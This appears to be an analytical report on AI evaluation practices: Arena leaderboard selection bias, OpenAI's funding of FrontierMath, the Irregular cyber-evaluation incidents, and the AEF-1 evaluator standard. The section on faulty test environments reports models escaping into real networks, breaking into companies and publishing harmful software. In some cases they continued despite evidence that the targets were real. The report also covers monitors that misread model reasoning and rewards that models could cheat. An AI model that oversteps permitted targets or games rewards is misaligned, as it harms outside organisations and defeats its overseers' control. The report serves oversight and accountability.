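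OpenAI could better support its efficiency claim by running its old and new testing procedures on the same model, preferably one with known flaws, and publishing what each found. Until someone does this, automation plausibly explains why familiar tests take less time, but it is a poor reason to give evaluators only a few days with a model that behaves in unfamiliar ways.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited access because they depend on developers' goodwill. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, argues that a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and that a longer wait before public release would come too late to prevent this. METR says that conventional pre-release tests cannot rule out that a model has learned to hide bad behaviour from a developer's monitoring, because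 ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

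## Leaderboards and benchmark firms that depend on the companies they rank

Two well-known evaluators have depended on the companies they rank, even though public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores, seem less reliant on developers' goodwill. Anyone can test a released model, but an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased one. LMArena gave developers private test runs and later sold them evaluations. Epoch AI built its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, with funding from OpenAI.

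### How votes become ratings

LMArena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena, and now calls itself Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would flatter a model that had faced weak opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, the site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks sports players. It finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, so that the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. On the usual scale, ignoring ties:

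P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A 100-point lead means voters should prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time, and a 15-point lead means 52%. The rating method can compare two models that were never matched directly by using opponents they share. But it assumes that the votes behind each rating are a representative sample, which isn't true when a developer can choose which results to publish.

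### Twenty-seven versions of Llama

Singh and colleagues examined about two million of these comparisons, which the site calls battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers, including both lead authors, work for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say the study began because Cohere suspected that the site was showing its model to voters less often than its rivals' models.

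The site let developers enter unreleased models under false names and keep the results private. To find these entries, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from January to March 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves. They traced 27 private models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. A separate leaderboard for models that interpret images had 16 more from Meta. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

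Private tests can inflate a rating in the same way as the repeated submissions in Dave and colleagues' simulation. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1,200, and the site measures each rating with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will be 1.54 standard errors too high on average, so a developer that publishes only that score can expect a rating of about 1,215.

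| Equally good variants tested | Expected rating of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 5 | 1,212 |
| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |

A 15-point gain corresponds to a small difference in quality, but it can decide a ranking. If a rival enters one equally good model and the site measures it just as precisely, its one measurement and the first company's ten are all equally likely to be the highest, so the rival has only a one in 11 chance of ranking first.

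Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059 with nine models in between. The margins of error were around 20 points or more each way, so the 17-point gap between the identical copies was well within the range of chance. The gap is therefore poor evidence of a fault in the voting, though it does illustrate the luck that a developer can exploit.

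### LMArena's reply

LMArena denied having a secret policy in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as the system could handle, and that large companies entered more because they had more models. It added that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, counting image models, which was two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

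The organisers also argued that the effect on ratings was small. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. This roughly fits the arithmetic above, since the best of 50 measurements is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 11 points if the standard error is about five. In the invented case, suppose the private test collected 1,000 votes and the released model then received 3,000 more. Pooling all the votes would cut the 15-point bonus to about four points, and discarding the private votes would remove it.

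The study's simulated gains were much larger, but its two figures do not agree. A summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena correctly pointed out that such figures depend entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

Real variants also differ in quality, so only part of the best score's advantage is luck. Suppose the ten variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, while the measurement error remains 10. The best score will then be about 34 points above the average variant's true rating. About 27 of those points reflect voters' real preference for the model, and the other seven are luck, which new votes will remove. LMArena regards the 27 points as a benefit, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. However, those points show only that the model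 is better at pleasing Arena's voters, and a developer that repeatedly selects for this may neglect other qualities.

The Llama 4 model that Meta entered on LMArena's leaderboard was different from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the public version, published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head battles, and promised to update its rules.

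### Unequal access to voters' questions

Developers also learn from the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this data from how many battles its models appeared in. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) received 29.7% between them and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. On its busiest day, one model from Google or OpenAI could appear in as many as 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. Private variants add to the imbalance, since the share of prompts the researchers collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when they went from one variant to three.

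LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's data and that the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama. Most of this dispute is about definitions, because the paper's figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%. LMArena also said it deliberately showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

To measure the effect of training on Arena data, the researchers trained copies of a model on different data mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it cannot show how human voters would rate the models. Models' scores on ArenaHard and Arena are highly correlated, but training on Arena data might not raise both equally.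 Still, the result suggests that Arena data can teach a model to do well on Arena-style questions without improving it much on other tasks.

### What Arena changed

In its reply, LMArena promised to mark some ratings as provisional and to list retired models publicly. Its September policy (LMArena, 2025) extended the provisional label, renamed "preliminary", to every model that had been tested anonymously, until the model received enough new votes after release. By the following spring, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also required developers that wanted an early public rating to confirm in writing that the tested model was the one they would release. Arena removes the rating if the two models differ, a rule that addresses the confusion over Llama 4.

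The next table compares the study's five recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated policy that appears to be the latest version.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including private variants | Arena gives private results only to the developer, which may withdraw a model during the test |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No stated limit except the system's capacity |
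| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | No quota |
| Choose models for battles fairly | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list |

Arena has thus reduced the effect of selective publication without ending the practice. Arena does not say in its policy whether a final rating still includes votes from the private test. It can choose to leave out older votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's ratings in July 2026 using only votes from 1 July onwards. The entry does not include a reason.

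Arena's changelog is an improvement because it lets outsiders see when a ranking moves for reasons other than the models' quality. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into side-by-side comparisons. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier part of the chat, so it corrected for both. In September it changed its "steerability" score, which had measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction. The new version also rewards models for needing no correction, a strength of the newest frontier models that Arena said the old score had missed. The change seems sensible, but it also favours the sort of companies that buy Arena's services, so a public record of it is useful.

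### From student project to paid evaluator

When the project became a company, LMArena said it had not fully worked out its business model. In September 2025, it launched a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with, and Roof and Drew of The Information reported that Microsoft was a customer.

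LMArena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, when its annualised revenue was a little over $30 million. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June. In October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

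Arena's customers pay for what they use, and Angelopoulos has acknowledged that this income is not recurring, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). A dissatisfied developer could therefore cut its spending quickly, which gives Arena a reason to avoid annoying its largest customers. But fees for the paid service cannot explain the private tests that Singh and colleagues documented, because those tests took place before the service existed. The organisers may instead have wanted early access to new models, which attract visitors.

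The conflict of interest matters more now that Arena has moved into safety. On 8 October 2026 it launched an Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents by how often they take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or claim to have finished work they have not done. Several models from OpenAI, an Arena customer, led the preliminary ranking. This is not evidence of favouritism, since they may have behaved best. Arena told Cadena 3 (*La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*) and other outlets that the world needs a neutral third party to measure such things. It could support its claim to be neutral by publishing how much each ranked developer pays it.

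Scale AI, which supplies developers with human-labelled training data, launched a rival to Arena's ranking called SEAL Showdown in September 2025 (Bloomberg, *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). A company that sells training data and also ranks its customers' models can introduce bias without intending to. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) simulated this with two imaginary companies, one staffed by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each company supplied 10,000 answers to train its own copy of a Mistral model, then judged both copies on 805 new prompts. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred its own 60.9% of the time. Converted to ratings, the first company would put its copy seven points ahead and the second would put its own 81 points ahead.

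The bias came from using the same judges to write the training answers and grade the results. Neither simulated company leaked questions or tried to help a customer. Human staff may have less uniform tastes than a language model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to Scale. Still, a developer would have a reason to prefer a ranking whose judges had also written the developer's training data.

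### What OpenAI bought from Epoch

FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch released in November 2024, depended on a single developer. More than 60 mathematicians contributed original problems, some of which would take a specialist days to solve. Epoch kept nearly all of the problems secret so that models could not learn the answers from the internet. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

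Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Many contributors learned of OpenAI's role only then or later. The issue drew wide attention in January 2025, after a LessWrong post complained that contributors had not known. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside.

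Epoch said its contract had barred it from revealing the arrangement until around the launch of o3. It admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors, and promised to be clearer with future contributors about funding and access from the start. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

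Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath, but a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it. It could use the problems to choose between several versions of a model, which would inflate its score in the same way as private testing on the Arena. Disclosure rules like those in the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, would help readers judge such a score but would not remove the developer's advantage.

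The 50 reserved problems offer a partial check, because a model that had benefited from the solutions to the other 250 should do worse on the reserved ones. But with so few reserved problems, a model that solves about 25% of problems would have to show a gap of more than about 13 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The check could therefore expose heavy cheating but might miss a modest advantage.

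The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch gave several possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and it had tested o3 on an earlier, smaller set of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. Because of these differences, the two scores don't show whether seeing the problems gave OpenAI an advantage.

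### Why good benchmarks attract too little money

OpenAI's money paid for problems that Epoch might otherwise have struggled to afford. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why such work tends to be underfunded. They write a model's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise / validity

where validity is how well the benchmark distinguishes between the best models. If validity falls by half, the noise doubles. Bias covers errors in a predictable direction, such as those caused by leaked questions.

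A benchmark's validity declines as models improve. A question is most useful when it is about as hard as the best models can manage, because one that they all get right or all get wrong doesn't distinguish between them. Earlier benchmarks quickly became too easy. Models surpassed the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, within 18 months of its introduction. Replacements have to be harder, so fewer people can write or check them, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises faster and faster as models improve.

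Regulators, customers and rival developers can read a published score without paying, so a benchmark producer captures only part of the value it creates. Suppose a benchmark's total value is twice the square root of the amount spent on its quality, both in millions of dollars. Society would gain most if the producer spent $1 million, but a producer that captured 30% of the value would maximise its own profit by spending only $90,000.

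These costs continue after publication. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, or well over a hundred. Professional mathematicians had written the problems, which had gone through review and been in use for up to 19 months. An error in an answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, and very few people are able to notice. A new benchmark attracts attention and funding, whereas rechecking an old one requires the same scarce experts and may embarrass its owner.

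Arena's $100 million in annualised revenue does not clearly contradict the theory's prediction that benchmarks will be underfunded. Its visitors write the questions and judge the answers for free, so it avoids the cost that Esposito and Zhang consider most important, and some of its revenue comes from the companies it ranks. The theory considers how much of a benchmark's value the producer captures, but who pays matters just as much, as it does with Vals AI. Customers choosing a model will pay for accuracy, while a developer may pay for early warning of problems, data that improves its model or a flattering rank.

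Esposito and Zhang recommend public or partly public funding. They also say a benchmark should publish its procedures so that outsiders can check them, but keep its current questions secret, because questions become useless once published. FrontierMath's original arrangement was nearly the reverse, since the company with the most at stake could see the questions, while contributors and the public did not know about the contract.

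### Would common test protocols help?

*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a May 2026 LessWrong post, proposes common test protocols that outside organisations would run. If every developer faced the same procedure, evaluators could no longer attract clients by offering an easier one. The minimum testing period in the worked example similarly removed the lenient evaluator's speed advantage.

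*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Of these 102,000 or so results, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings that another team would need to repeat the test.

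The two o3 scores would have been easier to interpret if an outside organisation had followed a common protocol, running the same problems with the same software and computing budget in December and April. The change in the model would then have been the main explanation for any difference. But OpenAI would still have seen most of the solutions, so the protocol would also need questions that no developer had bought, and someone other than a developer to fund writing them.

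Arena's history suggests that a shared procedure run by outsiders is not enough to make a ranking fair. The same voters and formula already ranked every model on its leaderboard, but some developers gained an advantage from the rules about entry and publication. To prevent this, a protocol would have to limit attempts, or require developers to register each one in advance and publish every result. Developers might then enter fewer experimental models, so the public would learn less about them before release. Developers could also run the same tests privately unless the organiser kept the questions secret.

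If everyone relies on one benchmark instead of several competing ones, errors like those in the original FrontierMath affect every result, and back-checks that only repeat the test will not reveal them. An organisation running a shared test would therefore need to reserve part of its budget for people who look for faults in the test itself, and pay them whether or not the developers like what they find.

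## Faulty test environments run by a shared contractor

Developers also share the contractors that build their test environments. In 2026, environments built by one contractor, Irregular, had an internet connection that should have been closed. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used it to break into the computers of real organisations. Irregular is based in Tel Aviv and has about 35 employees, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which relays reporting by CNBC.

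The tests that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ran with Irregular were capture-the-flag exercises. The model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a machine on a simulated network to retrieve hidden information. Developers switch off some safeguards for such tests, which is safe only if the model cannot reach anything outside the simulation.

### What the companies have disclosed

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching records of its own cyber evaluations for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, names Irregular as the partner whose environments were involved. Anthropic found that six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet had ended in attacks on a total of three organisations, the earliest in April.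 In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed an attack.

The search had missed some records. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in an environment built by the same partner. The faulty setup had therefore gone unnoticed for about half a year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other incidents of similar severity.

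| Developer | How it learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search, from 23 July | 30 July; 9 September for the fourth incident |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | From Irregular | The week of 3 August |
| Google | From Irregular, in late July | 18 September |

OpenAI (2026) gave an account much like Anthropic's. Irregular had been running tests that were supposed to be offline, but a model attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI treats this as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

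Meta said it had learned of a similar case from Irregular and was investigating. Irregular told the BBC that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that had already come to light, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*.

Google's three incidents took place in May, in a test run by Irregular, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google confirmed them only when the Wall Street Journal reported them. It had made sure the three affected companies knew, but saw no need to tell the public because the model had done no damage, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). Google says its model stopped in all three cases once it recognised the targets were real.

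Irregular's own statements are less clear. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August a company spokesperson would not say whether any other clients were affected. A week later Irregular published *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which attributes the problem to "a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic, however, had described a different scenario for each of its three July incidents. Irregular also wrote that it had waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google did not comment until five weeks later.

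The security researcher Alan Woodward accused Irregular of "marketing spin" that made several break-ins sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). His criticism is fair, although the incidents seem to share a cause. The number of organisations attacked is still unclear, partly because models from different developers may have attacked the same one.

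### The missing controls

The open connection was the main error, and other mistakes made it more dangerous. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, which gave them reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation, and it did not list permitted targets. Irregular had checked the name of one fictional company when it designed the exercise but had missed a real domain with the same name. In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, the model had trouble reaching its intended target and looked elsewhere.

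| Control | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Keep the model inside the simulation | The internet connection was open |
| Check before each run | Confirm that the isolation works, the task is solvable and no invented name belongs to a real organisation | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection |
| Live monitoring | Stop the run if the model goes beyond its permitted targets | The attacks continued, and Anthropic found them months later |
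| Duty to notify | Tell the developer, other clients and victims quickly | Irregular and OpenAI later called for clearer procedures |

Network isolation had failed, and the simplest remedy would have been to check for an open connection before each run. Such a connection is easy to detect, but attacks through it were rare. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it searched. A random 1% sample of all the transcripts would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Anthropic has acknowledged that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. Reviewers would also have had to recognise the attack in a transcript full of legitimate simulated ones, which Irregular says existing monitoring tools do badly.

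The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which gave live monitoring plenty of time to work. In a separate case, UK AISI began a cyber evaluation on 25 July in which it had deliberately given models internet access, and some went beyond their permitted targets. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. However, UK AISI did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

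Missing controls explain only part of what the models did. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developer intends. By September it had revised this view. Its researchers replayed parts of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful software, and added stronger hints that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to complete a task. It also said that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

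### One supplier, four developers

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the incidents largely reflected a problem at one supplier, although they looked like four developers losing control of four models. Irregular used the exercise with the unlucky company name for several customers. Reusing an exercise saves money and lets an evaluator compare models on the same task, but it exposes every customer to any fault in the exercise. A developer that wants to switch has few other specialists to choose from, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both continued to work with Irregular.

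A shared contractor can also pass a warning between developers. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. If each developer had used its own contractor, the other three might not have learned of the problem until they searched their own records. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents attacking third parties.

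OpenAI, Meta and Google nevertheless depended on a series of decisions by others. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's search, which led Irregular to examine tests for its other clients. By then, Google's incidents were two to three months old. A supplier like Irregular also has commercial reasons for discretion, since speaking publicly would embarrass the companies that pay it. Irregular said it had timed its public account out of respect for its customers' processes. The public therefore learned of Google's incidents about seven weeks after Google did.

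### Whether competition was to blame

Irregular blames human oversight for the name clash and weak internet controls for most of the other faults. Anthropic cites a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with its partner. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations about how the tests would run. Any link to competition is an inference, since Irregular, Anthropic and OpenAI do not attribute the faulty environments to cost, haste or pressure from clients.

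Irregular's short schedule makes the inference plausible. The company says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which involves at least thousands of simulations across several models. A single 34-hour run would take nearly half of the longer period. If staff found a fault partway through, they would have little time to correct it and start again. However, Irregular presents this schedule as background and does not say that developers demanded it or that a rival offered to work faster.

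Other evidence suggests that haste was not the cause. The fault lasted from January to July, through many evaluations, so Irregular had time between jobs to find it. Testing whether a machine can reach the internet should take minutes. Anthropic, which had no contract to win, did not run that test either. UK AISI, which does not depend on developers' fees, also let models go beyond their permitted targets, so this kind of failure can happen without commercial pressure.

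Anthropic links speed to lower quality in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. By spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could vet them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could obtain by cheating. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to its models' recklessness in the incidents. If so, haste was part of the reason the models attacked real systems, but it does not explain why Irregular's test environments were online.

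The cases better fit the problem of harm to outsiders in the earlier worked example. Isolating test environments protects organisations outside the contract, which may never discover who attacked them, so the evaluator and the developer can both neglect it even in a market with almost no competition. The cases fit the theory of a race to the bottom poorly, because nobody has identified a cheaper or less careful rival that took work from a better one.

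### Anthropic's new terms

Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July. Internal tests resumed soon after, and external tests of unreleased models had resumed by 31 August. During the pause, Anthropic built a system that steps in when a model tries to escape a test environment or use unexpected internet access. It blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person.

It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

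- Tests should run without internet access by default, with a connection only to the model itself. Evaluators should verify this before every evaluation.
- Before testing begins, the model should try to escape from the environment under close human supervision. Evaluators should also confirm that the task can be solved.
- The prompt should list permitted targets and actions, and tell the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that it has no access.
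- A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

Anthropic will consider exceptions for tests that need internet access, if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets. Real attackers use the internet, so a completely sealed test may underestimate what a model could do for them. Irregular makes the same point and plans to publish a white paper on internet access during evaluations.

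These terms address three of the four controls in the table, but set no deadline for telling the developer, the evaluator's other clients or the victims about an incident. OpenAI has promised to review its own notification procedures for outside testing. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how they will share evidence such as transcripts. It has also promised to record each test's setup more clearly with its customers, recheck invented names before each run and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

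The effectiveness of monitoring will also depend on the evidence it uses. When Anthropic tested its new tools on the old incidents, the live blocking system reliably caught the dangerous behaviour. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as a simulation. Network traffic is harder to misread, since it shows connections to outside addresses regardless of what the model believes about them.

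The same terms apply to every outside cyber tester of Anthropic's unreleased models, so no evaluator should be able to win Anthropic's work by skipping these checks if someone verifies compliance. But the terms do not guarantee evaluators any extra time. If the turnaround remains 48 to 72 hours, checking the environment will leave them less time to test the model.

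## Two voluntary standards for outside evaluators

Anthropic's new terms apply only to organisations that run cyber tests on its unreleased models. Two groups outside the developers have proposed voluntary standards for the wider field. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits of AI developers, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for describing how deep an audit went.

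### How evaluators came to write their own rules

The Forum dates from December 2025, and evaluators wrote its standard themselves. According to METR's *Progress Report* for September to November 2025, METR staff contributed to AEF-1. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risks, says it also co-developed the standard. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, chairs the Forum.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have no uniform set of rules and much less power than the companies they assess. An evaluator that negotiates alone for more time or for the right to publish has to worry that a rival will settle for less. A shared minimum standard might ease this problem, because if both evaluators adopted it, each could refuse worse terms with less fear of losing the work.

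The standard's full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators complete for each evaluation.

### What AEF-1 covers

The evaluator SecureBio has published principles for how it applies the standard. They group the standard's requirements under access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods, and protection of sensitive information.

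SecureBio tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools, settings and safeguards, to see what an ordinary user could obtain. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety training, to see what someone could obtain after getting around the safeguards. SecureBio reports which versions it had and for how long. If its access was too limited to judge some aspect of the model, it says so in its public report.

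This approach makes weak access visible but does not prevent it. A developer could offer one week of access to an early checkpoint, and the evaluator could accept and disclose those limits. This is still better than a system card that mentions an outside test without its length, because readers who know the limits can discount the result.

Under section 2.2 of AEF-1, a company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator of its system. The evaluator can still charge fees. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, does other assessments for free, and discloses which arrangement applies. It never accepts payment that depends on the result.

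A ban on tying payment to results prevents the most blatant bribes, but a developer can still reward a lenient evaluator by hiring it again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who has written bills on AI auditors, sees a possible conflict of interest in evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

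Section 2.4 requires evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest and covers some specific cases, such as a competitor's stake in the evaluator. One checklist item is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

The remaining requirements concern what evaluators do with their evidence. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. It lists the tests it ran, along with the supporting software and settings another team would need to repeat them. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information for redaction, but may not use redaction to hide poor performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

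Some of SecureBio's practices go further than AEF-1. It keeps some test questions entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on those questions with their scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have benefited from a leak. SecureBio also puts distinctive text into its tests so it can search for public copies. It gives developers only summary scores, withholds the answers, and forbids them to train on any part of its tests. Similar rules would have kept OpenAI from seeing the solutions to most of FrontierMath.

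### METR's use of the standard

METR published a completed AEF-1 checklist with its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. In the report, METR was open about its dependence on the companies, but Bak-Coleman later noticed that the checklist was less informative about a member of METR's staff.

A second METR assessment put more strain on the redaction rules. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks and interviewed Anthropic employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI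 explained much of the speedup.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

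METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it, but readers can't tell from this how much faster the latest year was than the one before. If a model's score on some scale rose by 10 points in each of the two earlier years and by 20 in the latest, progress in the latest year was twice as fast as in the year before. If the earlier gains were 8 and 12 points, METR's statement would still be true, but progress in the latest year would be only 1.67 times as fast. Readers would need yearly figures to distinguish these cases. According to NDTV, the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, and METR's team had some disagreements about them.

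Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He said METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions, many of which he shared.

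McCandlish's reason is plausible, but Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decided what to withhold. Readers have METR's word that the missing evidence supports its conclusions. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might read it differently. Anthropic could let another evaluator examine the same material in confidence and publish only whether it agreed. This would resemble Gujarat's back-checks and would not give rivals the roadmap McCandlish fears.

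METR also disclosed that one of its evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. The evaluator did not yet work there, so METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Anthropic was preparing that month for what could be the largest public share offering ever, so a job there might have been worth a great deal.

It is unclear which way such an interest would push the result, because investors might welcome evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, while regulators might worry about it. There is also no evidence that the job talks changed the report. A stricter rule would have taken the evaluator off the assessment as soon as the talks began, so readers would not have had to wonder whether the talks influenced it.

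### An adopter that needs permission to publish

The standard can also conflict with an evaluator's contract. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish under the terms for this review. METR negotiated better terms for its later work inside Anthropic.

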